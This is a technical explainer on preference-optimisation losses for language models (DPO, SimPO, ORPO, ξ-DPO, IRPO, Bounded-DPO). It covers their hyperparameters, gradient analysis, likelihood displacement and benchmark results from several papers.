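Using a β from DPO in SimPO would be a serious mistake. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the target margin γ/β would be 10, so chosen tokens would have to be, on average, about 22,000 times as probable as rejected ones. No pair of fluent responses could come close, so every pair would keep nearly the same weight in the gradient throughout training.

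### What happens when γ changes

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with a range of margins. As γ increased, the model's scores ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the length-controlled win rate rose and then fell. The ranking measure uses existing responses, so it doesn't detect damage to the text the model writes itself. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which Meng and colleagues warn can eventually make the output degenerate. They suggest that the best γ balances clear separation between responses against sensible probabilities, but they didn't test this.

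They also removed the margin altogether.

| | Mistral-Base, γ = 1.6 | Mistral-Base, γ = 0 | Mistral-Instruct, γ = 0.3 | Mistral-Instruct, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 21.5% | 16.8% | 32.1% | 30.9% |
| Raw win rate | 20.8% | 14.3% | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 16.6% | 11.7% | 21.0% | 20.5% |

The margin made a large difference only on Mistral-Base, where removing it lowered the target from 0.80 to 0. On Mistral-Instruct, the target was only 0.12, so training without a margin was almost the same. The win rates there have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is larger than all three differences. Even without a margin, SimPO scored 1.7 and 4.1 points higher than DPO in the two setups. DPO, which already has a separate margin for each pair, did not benefit from a fixed one.

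A more extreme test in *ξ-DPO* used SimPO to train Pythia-2.8B on pairs with small and large reward gaps, with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper lists β and γ, and the table adds the target they imply.

| γ | Small-gap pairs (β = 2): target | Win rate | Large-gap pairs (β = 10): target | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.1 | 30.2% |

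The researchers conclude that γ matters much more on small-gap data. But they used different values of β for the two kinds of data, so the same γ set a target five times as high on the small-gap pairs. A target of 3 requires chosen tokens to be 20 times as probable as rejected ones, which could ruin a model on any data. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the target. Its results fit a simpler explanation, that moderate changes to the target have little effect and a very high target ruins the model.

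### ORPO's λ is a weight

Because ORPO's λ is outside the sigmoid, it doesn't change which pairs count most within the preference term. It only changes how much the term matters next to the SFT loss on the chosen response. (In a later comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β inside the sigmoid as well.)

In the worked pair, the SFT term pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up with a force of 1. With λ = 0.1, the preference term adds 0.08 to that and pushes the rejected response down with a force of 0.07, so ORPO is close to plain SFT. With λ = 1, the preference term's forces become 0.76 and 0.66.

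Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, although they write that ORPO needs no special hyperparameter beyond the learning rate and the number of epochs.

They also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the log-probabilities.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
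| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

λ therefore determines whether ORPO mainly teaches the chosen responses or mainly separates the two. On MT-Bench, the model with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with 0.1 on extraction, maths and reasoning, and better on humanities, science and roleplay. Hong and colleagues think that a strong preference term makes the model fit the chosen responses too closely, which helps with open-ended questions and hurts on those with a definite answer. This is plausible, but MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the evidence is thin. They conclude that the right λ depends on the model and its purpose.

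Some code libraries, including Hugging Face's TRL, call ORPO's λ "beta", which makes it easy to copy a value from the wrong method. A DPO β of 0.1 is also a reasonable λ. But a SimPO β of 2, used as λ, would make the preference term 20 times as heavy as in Hong and colleagues' Mistral model, and a β of 10 would make it 100 times as heavy. A library's default values may also suit only one of the methods it supports, so setting each value explicitly is safer.

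### Performance beyond the best run

Most papers compare the best run of each method, but someone who can do only a few runs needs to know how well a typical setting performs. Ahrabian and colleagues designed their study around this question. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, and scored the responses with a separate reward model.

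The experiments covered five values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5, and six for length-normalised DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5. For SimPO, they combined four values of β, from 1.0 to 2.5, with six of γ, from 0.5 to 1.6. They also varied the learning rate and used either one or three training epochs. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours and did not include ORPO.

The table compares the best run of each method. The figures for length-normalised DPO and SimPO are relative changes from DPO's.

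| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen response | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Wins against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |

The methods' best models were nearly equal in quality. SimPO's beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%.

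The differences grew when Ahrabian and colleagues compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, and DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Across the whole grid, SimPO and length-normalised DPO scored higher on average than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. Lowering β improved DPO's average results but made them vary more, and 0.05 was the best compromise.

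Part of DPO's disadvantage may come from the choice of grid. The largest β for DPO was 50 times the smallest, compared with only 2.5 times for SimPO, and a wider grid will usually include more bad settings. The study reports widening each range until performance levelled off or became extremely unstable, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't equalise the ranges. SimPO's targets in this grid ran from 0.2 to 1.6, well below the 3.0 at which the Pythia model collapsed. The study therefore shows that SimPO is robust within a sensible range, and that DPO is less robust over a much wider one.

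Ahrabian and colleagues recommend trying SimPO first, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ around 1.2. These settings give a target margin (γ/β) of about 0.8 to 1.2, which is at or above the highest that Meng and colleagues used. Ahrabian and colleagues suspect that a lower β worked better for them because the average response length in their training data was different.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favorable view of SimPO. It trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with β fixed at 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.4, and found that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate depended strongly on γ. The target margins (γ/β) ran only from 0.12 to 0.56, so extreme values can't be the reason. The two studies used different models, data and measures of quality, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. SimPO's robustness on Phi-3 Medium may therefore not carry over to other models.

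### Methods that set the margin from the data

ξ-DPO replaces both β and γ with a single setting, ξ. Writing $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, it measures the gap as a share of their combined size:

$$m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}}=\big[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)\big]^2$$

Multiplying both averages by β would leave $m$ unchanged, so β drops out. $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size, so a pair that has passed the target has almost no further effect. In the worked pair, $m$ is 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. With ξ = 0.35, the loss is (0.35 − 0.11)², or about 0.057.

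The user chooses ξ by computing $m$ for every pair with the starting model and taking a high percentile, which needs no training runs. The researchers recommend the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the data and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. They reason that a strong reward model can distinguish responses of similar quality and so produces pairs with small gaps.

The table gives length-controlled win rates from *ξ-DPO*. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that uses a reference model to adjust the margin for each pair.

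| Model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2% | 31.6% | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 51.9% | 36.5% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3% | 24.0% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4% | 56.2% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on all four. It was also stable near the recommended percentiles. Moving from the 95th to the 90th lowered the win rate on the relabelled Llama 3 data by 1.1 points, and moving from the 99.9th to the 97th lowered it on Mistral by 0.8.

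Choosing the wrong percentile did much more harm. Using the 99.9th on the relabelled Llama 3 data lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%, and the model began to repeat itself. On Mistral, the 95th percentile gave 29.3%, slightly below SimPO. The user therefore still has to choose the percentile, and the measured gaps don't show which one to use. The 95th percentile of $m$ was 0.33 in the Llama 3 data that the researchers class as large-gap and 0.35 in the data that they class as small-gap. Despite this similarity, their rule set ξ to 0.90 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The rule seems to depend on how much the user trusts the labels, not on the size of the gaps.

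ξ-DPO's advantage also nearly vanished on a task with checkable answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries and ran the queries to check the results. ξ-DPO got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7%, up from 51.0% before preference training. SimPO reached this with settings carried over from earlier work, without any tuning for the task.

Jang and colleagues' method, IRPO, learns a separate margin for each pair. They change the RLHF objective so that it keeps the policy close to whatever process wrote the chosen responses and away from whatever wrote the rejected ones. The resulting loss contains the ratio between the probabilities that these two unknown processes give to a response. To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If the classifier gives a response a probability $D$ of being a chosen one, the ratio is $D/(1-D)$.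 The margin for a pair is then

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{D_w}{1-D_w}-\log\frac{D_l}{1-D_l}\right)$$

For example, if the classifier gives the chosen response 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3, the margin is 2.2β. Pairs that are easy to tell apart get larger margins.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | IRPO, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 39.0% | 43.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 46.6% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
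| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.8% | 17.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 25.4% | 32.8% | 28.0% |

The length-normalised version of IRPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings, but it beat SimPO in only one. Its margins may be too small. Length normalisation divides the classifier's log-odds by the number of tokens, so the log-odds of two 100-token responses would have to differ by 80 to match the target of 0.8 that suited Mistral-Base, and few classifiers are that certain. IRPO's 17.8% on Mistral-Base is also close to the 16.8% that Meng and colleagues got from SimPO with no margin. Without length normalisation, IRPO scored 12.9% there, and its answers were about twice as long.

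### How many runs a search takes

Meng and colleagues first tested several batch sizes and numbers of epochs, then used a batch size of 128 and one epoch for every method. They tried four learning rates for each method. The table shows how many runs it would take to try every combination in their ranges.

| Method | Values searched | Combinations | With four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 of β | 3 | 12 |
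| ORPO | 4 of λ | 4 | 16 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 12 | 48 |

Later researchers widened SimPO's hyperparameter search. Jang and colleagues list three values of β, for a total of 72 runs, and *ξ-DPO* lists four, which would make 96 runs with the same four learning rates. The ξ-DPO method needs only two runs per learning rate if the user tries both percentiles.

This can easily outweigh the time that SimPO saves by having no reference model. On 16 A100 GPUs, Jang and colleagues measured 2.0 hours per run for DPO and 1.5 for SimPO. At a single learning rate, their full search would take 6 hours for DPO, 27 for SimPO and 11 for IRPO, whose runs are longer because of the classifier. With four learning rates, these totals would rise to 24, 108 and 44 hours.

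A larger grid also gives a method more chances of a lucky score. If all hyperparameter settings were equally good and scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in Meng and colleagues' four main settings, so this kind of luck can explain only a small part of its lead.

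The range of learning rates matters as much as the number of runs. Meng and colleagues searched from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every method, but Hong and colleagues had trained ORPO at 8 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the top of that range. Hong and colleagues started from base models, which have more to learn, so the higher rate may not suit ORPO when it starts from an SFT model, though Meng and colleagues did not search high enough to test this.

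## How strongly each loss pushes down the rejected response

Each training step on a preference pair pulls the chosen response's log-probability up and pushes the rejected response's down. For DPO, ORPO and SimPO alike, the step follows

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=c_w\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-c_l\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where $c_w$ is the strength of the pull and $c_l$ the strength of the push, both per unit of summed log-probability. Only these two numbers differ between the methods. With $g$ for the gap between DPO's two implicit rewards and $d$ for the gap between average log-probabilities, they are

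$$\text{DPO:}\quad c_w=c_l=\beta\,\sigma(-g)$$

$$\text{SimPO:}\quad c_w=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)}{|y_w|},\qquad c_l=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)}{|y_l|}$$

$$\text{ORPO:}\quad c_w=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\left(1+\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_w}\right),\qquad c_l=\frac{1}{|y_l|}\cdot\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_l}$$

In ORPO, $\delta$ is the rejected response's share of the summed odds, $\text{odds}_l/(\text{odds}_w+\text{odds}_l)$, and the 1 in $c_w$ comes from the SFT term. The table adds ORPO's values for the worked pair to the DPO and SimPO values given earlier.

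| | Pull on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response | Push divided by pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.033 | 1 |
| SimPO | 0.013 | 0.026 | 2 |
| ORPO | 0.0108 | 0.0013 | 0.12 |

The last column, which divides the push on the rejected response by the pull on the chosen one, is the most informative. Comparing methods within the other columns means little, because people train the three methods at different learning rates. DPO's ratio is always 1. SimPO's ratio depends only on the lengths of the responses. It is 2 here because the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, and it would be 0.5 if the lengths were swapped. ORPO's ratio is about one eighth with λ = 0.1 and would be 0.75 with λ = 1.

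### ORPO pushes hardest on likely responses

The factor $1/(1-P)$ in ORPO comes from differentiating the log odds. It equals 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1, 2 when $P$ is 0.5 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9, so it strengthens the push on rejected responses that the model finds likely. Hong and colleagues state the reverse in one sentence of their paper, where they write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. Their next sentence, on chosen responses, has the direction right. (Their printed gradient of the preference term also lacks a minus sign.)

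The amplification has less effect than it seems to. When a model is nearly certain of a token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is close to zero, and for a one-token response the amplification factor exactly cancels this decrease. ORPO therefore keeps pushing down rejected responses the model finds very likely, which DPO and SimPO would barely move. Even so, with λ = 0.1 the push is rarely close in strength to the SFT term. If the worked pair's rejected response had $P$ = 0.9, the force on its average log-probability would be 0.92, compared with 1 for the SFT term's pull on the chosen response. At the actual $P$ of 0.37, it is 0.07.

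### When the push fades

DPO pushes down the rejected response less strongly as the reward gap grows. The sigmoid factor in its gradient is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20. Two 100-token responses reach this difference if each chosen token gains 0.1 in log-probability and each rejected token loses 0.1. Two 10-token responses would need per-token changes ten times as large.

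SimPO's factor drops to 0.5 only when the gap reaches γ, so with γ = 1 it is still 0.27 at a gap of 2. The factor in ORPO's preference term falls as the odds ratio grows, at the same rate as DPO's, but the SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response however well the model separates the pair. Late in training, ORPO therefore trains the model almost entirely to imitate the chosen responses.

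### What the gradients predict for bad, close and mislabelled responses

The strength of the push depends only on probabilities, lengths and settings, so we can predict from the gradients how each method should treat different kinds of rejected response. As in the worked pair, the chosen response has 100 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.8. The table compares three rejected responses of the same length at the start of training. One is obviously bad and unlikely, one is nearly as good as the chosen response, and one is better than the chosen response but mislabelled as rejected. The table gives the push on each as a multiple of the push on the nearly-as-good one.

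| Rejected response | Average log-probability | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously bad | −2.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Nearly as good | −0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly labelled | −0.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.99 |

An obviously bad rejected response should have little effect in SimPO or ORPO, because the policy already gives it a much lower probability than the chosen response. DPO initially pushes it down as hard as any other rejected response, because every pair starts with a reward gap of zero. The gap should then grow quickly and the push should weaken. This assumes that the bad response is also improbable. A fluent answer with a false fact may be as probable as a correct one, and all three losses would then treat it like a rejected response that is nearly as good as the chosen one.

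The loss keeps pushing the rejected response down strongly for longer when that response is nearly as good as the chosen one. The two texts share much of their wording, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too, and the gap between them grows slowly. SimPO adds to the push because it uses the same target margin for these pairs as for pairs with an obviously bad rejected response, although the difference in quality may be tiny.

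A wrong label should hurt the methods in different ways. When the two responses are equally long, DPO and SimPO push the better response down as hard as they push the worse one up. In DPO, the problem can grow during training because correctly labelled pairs teach the policy the opposite preference. The mislabelled pair's reward gap may then turn negative, and at a gap of −1 its sigmoid factor is 0.73. ORPO with λ = 0.1 pushes the better response down only weakly but pushes the worse one up almost seven times as hard, so most of the harm should come from imitating a poor answer. Experiments that change the rejected responses or flip labels can test these predictions.

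### Why the chosen response can become less likely too

In practice, raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's interfere with each other, which the analysis so far ignores. The chosen response often loses probability even as its lead over the rejected one grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

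Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the interference to what they call gradient entanglement. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the gradients of the two summed log-probabilities. After one small step with learning rate η, the log-probabilities change by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx\eta\left(c_w\|u_w\|^2-c_l\langle u_w,u_l\rangle\right)$$

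$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx\eta\left(c_w\langle u_w,u_l\rangle-c_l\|u_l\|^2\right)$$

The inner product $\langle u_w,u_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it is large, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, and raising the chosen response also raises the rejected one.

For instance, suppose $\|u_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|u_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product of $u_w$ and $u_l$ is 5. With equal pull and push, as in DPO, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and that of the rejected response by 5 − 9 = −4, in units of $\eta c_w$. The gap grows by 3, so the loss falls, but both responses become less likely. Yuan and colleagues find that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one, which makes this the usual outcome. The rejected gradient is probably larger because the gradient of a token's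 log-probability grows as the token becomes less probable.

Yuan and colleagues leave ORPO out of their comparison, but their formula covers it. If the downward push on the rejected response is a tenth as strong as the upward push on the chosen one, the same gradients would raise the chosen response by 3.5 and the rejected one by 4.1. ORPO with a small λ thus largely avoids displacement but sometimes makes the rejected response more likely. This fits Hong and colleagues' training curves, where λ = 0.1 lowered neither response and λ = 1 lowered both.

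In SimPO, the outcome depends on the lengths of the two responses. Suppose the chosen response is twice as long and its gradient twice as large, with $\|u_w\|$ = 2, $\|u_l\|$ = 1 and an inner product of 1.2. DPO would change the log-probability of the chosen response by +2.8 and that of the rejected one by +0.2, so the rejected response would become more likely. SimPO gives the rejected response's gradient twice the weight because that response is half as long, and the changes become +1.6 and −0.8. Length normalisation can make it easier to move the two responses in opposite directions when their lengths differ a lot, but it has no effect on this when the lengths are equal.

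Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with a range of losses. On Mistral, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO, and their average log-probabilities fell under SimPO. The chosen response's log-probability rose under four losses that protect it directly, three of them with an SFT term. SimPO's length normalisation therefore did not prevent displacement on this dataset. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that a larger γ lowers the chosen responses' average log-probability.

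### Shared tokens

Gradients overlap most where two responses contain the same words. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of short statements. In one dataset, the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In others, the same words followed either label, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response's log-probability rose with the single-word responses but fell when the responses shared an ending, and it fell further when that ending was longer.

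The token-level gradients explain why. On the words "positive" and "negative", the gradients pointed in opposing directions, so DPO could raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. On the identical words, the gradients were close to parallel, so the increase from the chosen response and the decrease from the rejected one nearly cancelled. In a simplified model, Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response gains probability at the token where the responses differ and loses some at each shared token afterwards, so the losses over a long shared ending can outweigh the gain.

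However, the chosen response's probability fell in these runs even though the formula's exact condition for a fall did not hold. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their one-step approximation is too loose. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the role of shared tokens than for the exact condition.

### Displacement with a single token

Shared tokens can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token responses. They used DPO to train on one prompt at a time, each containing a statement and asking whether the model agrees. The table shows some of the response pairs and the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

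| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Rising tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, training could teach the model the opposite answer. For example, training it to prefer "No" over "Never" could teach it to answer "Yes".

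Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each token by the inner product of the hidden state and that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

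In an invented example, each token has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how common it is as a plain answer. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.5, 1), towards plain answers and away from negative ones. Adding this direction to the hidden state once raises the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Yes" by 1.5. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", adding it five times leaves "No" at about 10% and "Yes" at about 90%.

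The two papers' results are consistent. Yuan and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both prove that the chosen token gains probability in the one-token case if the hidden state is frozen. Displacement appears once training can change the hidden state, as it does in a real model.

### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Then

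$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

They picked groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score and trained a model on each group with DPO. In every model they tested, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more as the score increased, and it rose when the score was low. The DPO-Positive paper had earlier attributed the fall to pairs with few edits between the two responses, but edit distance did not predict it in these experiments.

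In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so each extra rejected token raises the score. SimPO should be less affected by these pairs because it divides by length, which means it pushes a short chosen response up harder than it pushes a long rejected one down. Razin and colleagues prove that such a weighting adds an upward force on the chosen response. The extra force points down when the chosen response is longer. They also prove that an SFT term always adds an upward force. This applies to ORPO's SFT term, although they leave ORPO itself to future work.

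### When displacement undoes safety training

Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so the lost probability presumably goes to other good answers. To find a case where displacement would matter, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

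The training was meant only to make the models refuse more, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests before training, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. As with "No" and "Never", pushing down one refusal took probability from refusals in general.

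Adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates further. ORPO's SFT term might give similar protection, but this experiment did not include ORPO or SimPO. The dataset was also unusual, because most of its pairs compare two responses of the same kind.

### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

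Besides similarity, displacement can result from lowering a rejected response that already has a low probability. A model converts scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. When gradient descent lowers one output's log-probability, it reduces that output's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely output gains the most. The table shows one large step for two invented distributions, with no loss term that directly raises the chosen output.

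| Output | Rejected output unlikely: before | After | Rejected output likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely alternative | 60% | 68% | 30% | 43% |
| Chosen | 30% | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| Other | 9.9% | 6.8% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.02% | 50% | 32% |

Pushing down a likely rejected response frees enough probability for all other responses to become more likely. If the rejected response is already unlikely, pushing it down frees almost no probability but still sharpens the distribution, so the chosen response loses probability to the response that was already most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect.

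At a single position, an equally strong pull on the chosen token would cancel the effect. In full responses, the two texts diverge after their first different token, so the push happens in contexts where no matching pull exists. Its influence then spreads to similar contexts. Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) describes this spread with a formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. For a step on prompt $x$, the log-probabilities of all outputs for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

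$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the loss's gradient with respect to the logits, which contains the pull or push. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model processes the two prompts, and so how much of the step carries over. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) and uses it to flag harmful tokens before an update.

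*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well. DPO's weight shrinks on such pairs, but often not enough to suppress the push. By the same reasoning, SimPO should squeeze less than DPO at the start of training when the rejected response has a low average log-probability, since SimPO's push on the obviously bad response above was already down to about an eighth. ORPO's small λ should limit the effect further. Both predictions are inferred from the gradients rather than measured.

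DPO can shift probability to responses that never appear in the training pairs. In a toy experiment, Yan, Miao and colleagues (*3D-Properties*, 2025) trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which were absent from the training pairs. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The network saw the same pairs for hundreds of epochs, so the effect is much stronger than in ordinary training.

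### Does the rejected response dominate DPO?

Yan and colleagues argue that DPO gradually comes to only suppress rejected responses. They start from the same ratio of derivatives as the LD-DPO paper and add that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability goes to infinity as that probability approaches zero. They find the same for SimPO whenever β is smaller than the number of tokens in the rejected response, which it nearly always is.

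As with LD-DPO, this imbalance comes from the choice of variable for differentiation. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives shrink to zero together. In their own token-level analysis, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients from the two responses have the same scale. They also find that reward models, unlike DPO, have balanced gradients, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards. DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards.

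*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't rely on the variable. For a single pair, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability is zero, whatever the chosen response's probability. A policy that gives the chosen response 10% and the rejected one 0% therefore has the same loss as one that gives the chosen response 100%. The loss doesn't determine where the other 90% goes. SimPO has the same gap, and ORPO would too without its SFT term.

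Flex-DPO, proposed by Yan and colleagues, gives the chosen and rejected responses separate values of β, so that the push on the rejected response can be weakened if it is too strong. On a poem-writing task, with the chosen response's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β to about 0.08 improved the scores, and lowering it further made them worse. On maths, a rejected-response β as low as 0.01 still beat ordinary DPO. Some push is evidently useful, and the right amount depends on the task.

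### DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO

DPO-Positive acts on the chosen response. It subtracts a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid whenever the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda_+\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

where $\lambda_+$ sets the size of the penalty and is usually 5. In the worked pair, the chosen response has risen by 5, so the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. Suppose instead that the chosen response had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 12. The reward gap would still be 0.7, and DPO would pull and push with a strength of 0.033 as before. DPO-Positive would pull with 0.51 and push with 0.09, until the chosen response recovered.

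Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive's penalty only stops the chosen response's probability from falling and does not push it higher. In their toy task, that probability stayed near its starting value on one prompt. But with a real model, Qwen 0.5B, DPO-Positive did raise the probability of the chosen responses, as Yuan and colleagues had found with Mistral, so the theoretical weakness seems to matter less in practice.

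Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits the push. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda_{\text{mix}}\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda_{\text{mix}})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The mixture can't drop below the reference model's share, however far the policy lowers the rejected response's probability, so lowering that probability alone can't keep reducing the loss. Cho and colleagues prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest only when the chosen response has a probability of 1 and the rejected one 0. They also prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda_{\text{mix}}$ of its original probability if the loss on the pair falls at every step, which training on many pairs at once doesn't guarantee.

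With $\lambda_{\text{mix}}$ = 0.5, Bounded-DPO's pull in the worked pair is 0.036 and its push is 0.004. The ratio of push to pull, 0.12, happens to match ORPO's. The push is weak because the rejected response's summed log-probability has already fallen by 2, which leaves the response at 14% of its original probability. Over 50 tokens, that is a fall of only 0.04 per token, so for long responses the push nearly vanishes after a very small per-token change.

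Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The models for GSM8K trained on a separate dataset of reasoning problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| ORPO | 25.8 | – | – |
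| DPO with SFT loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

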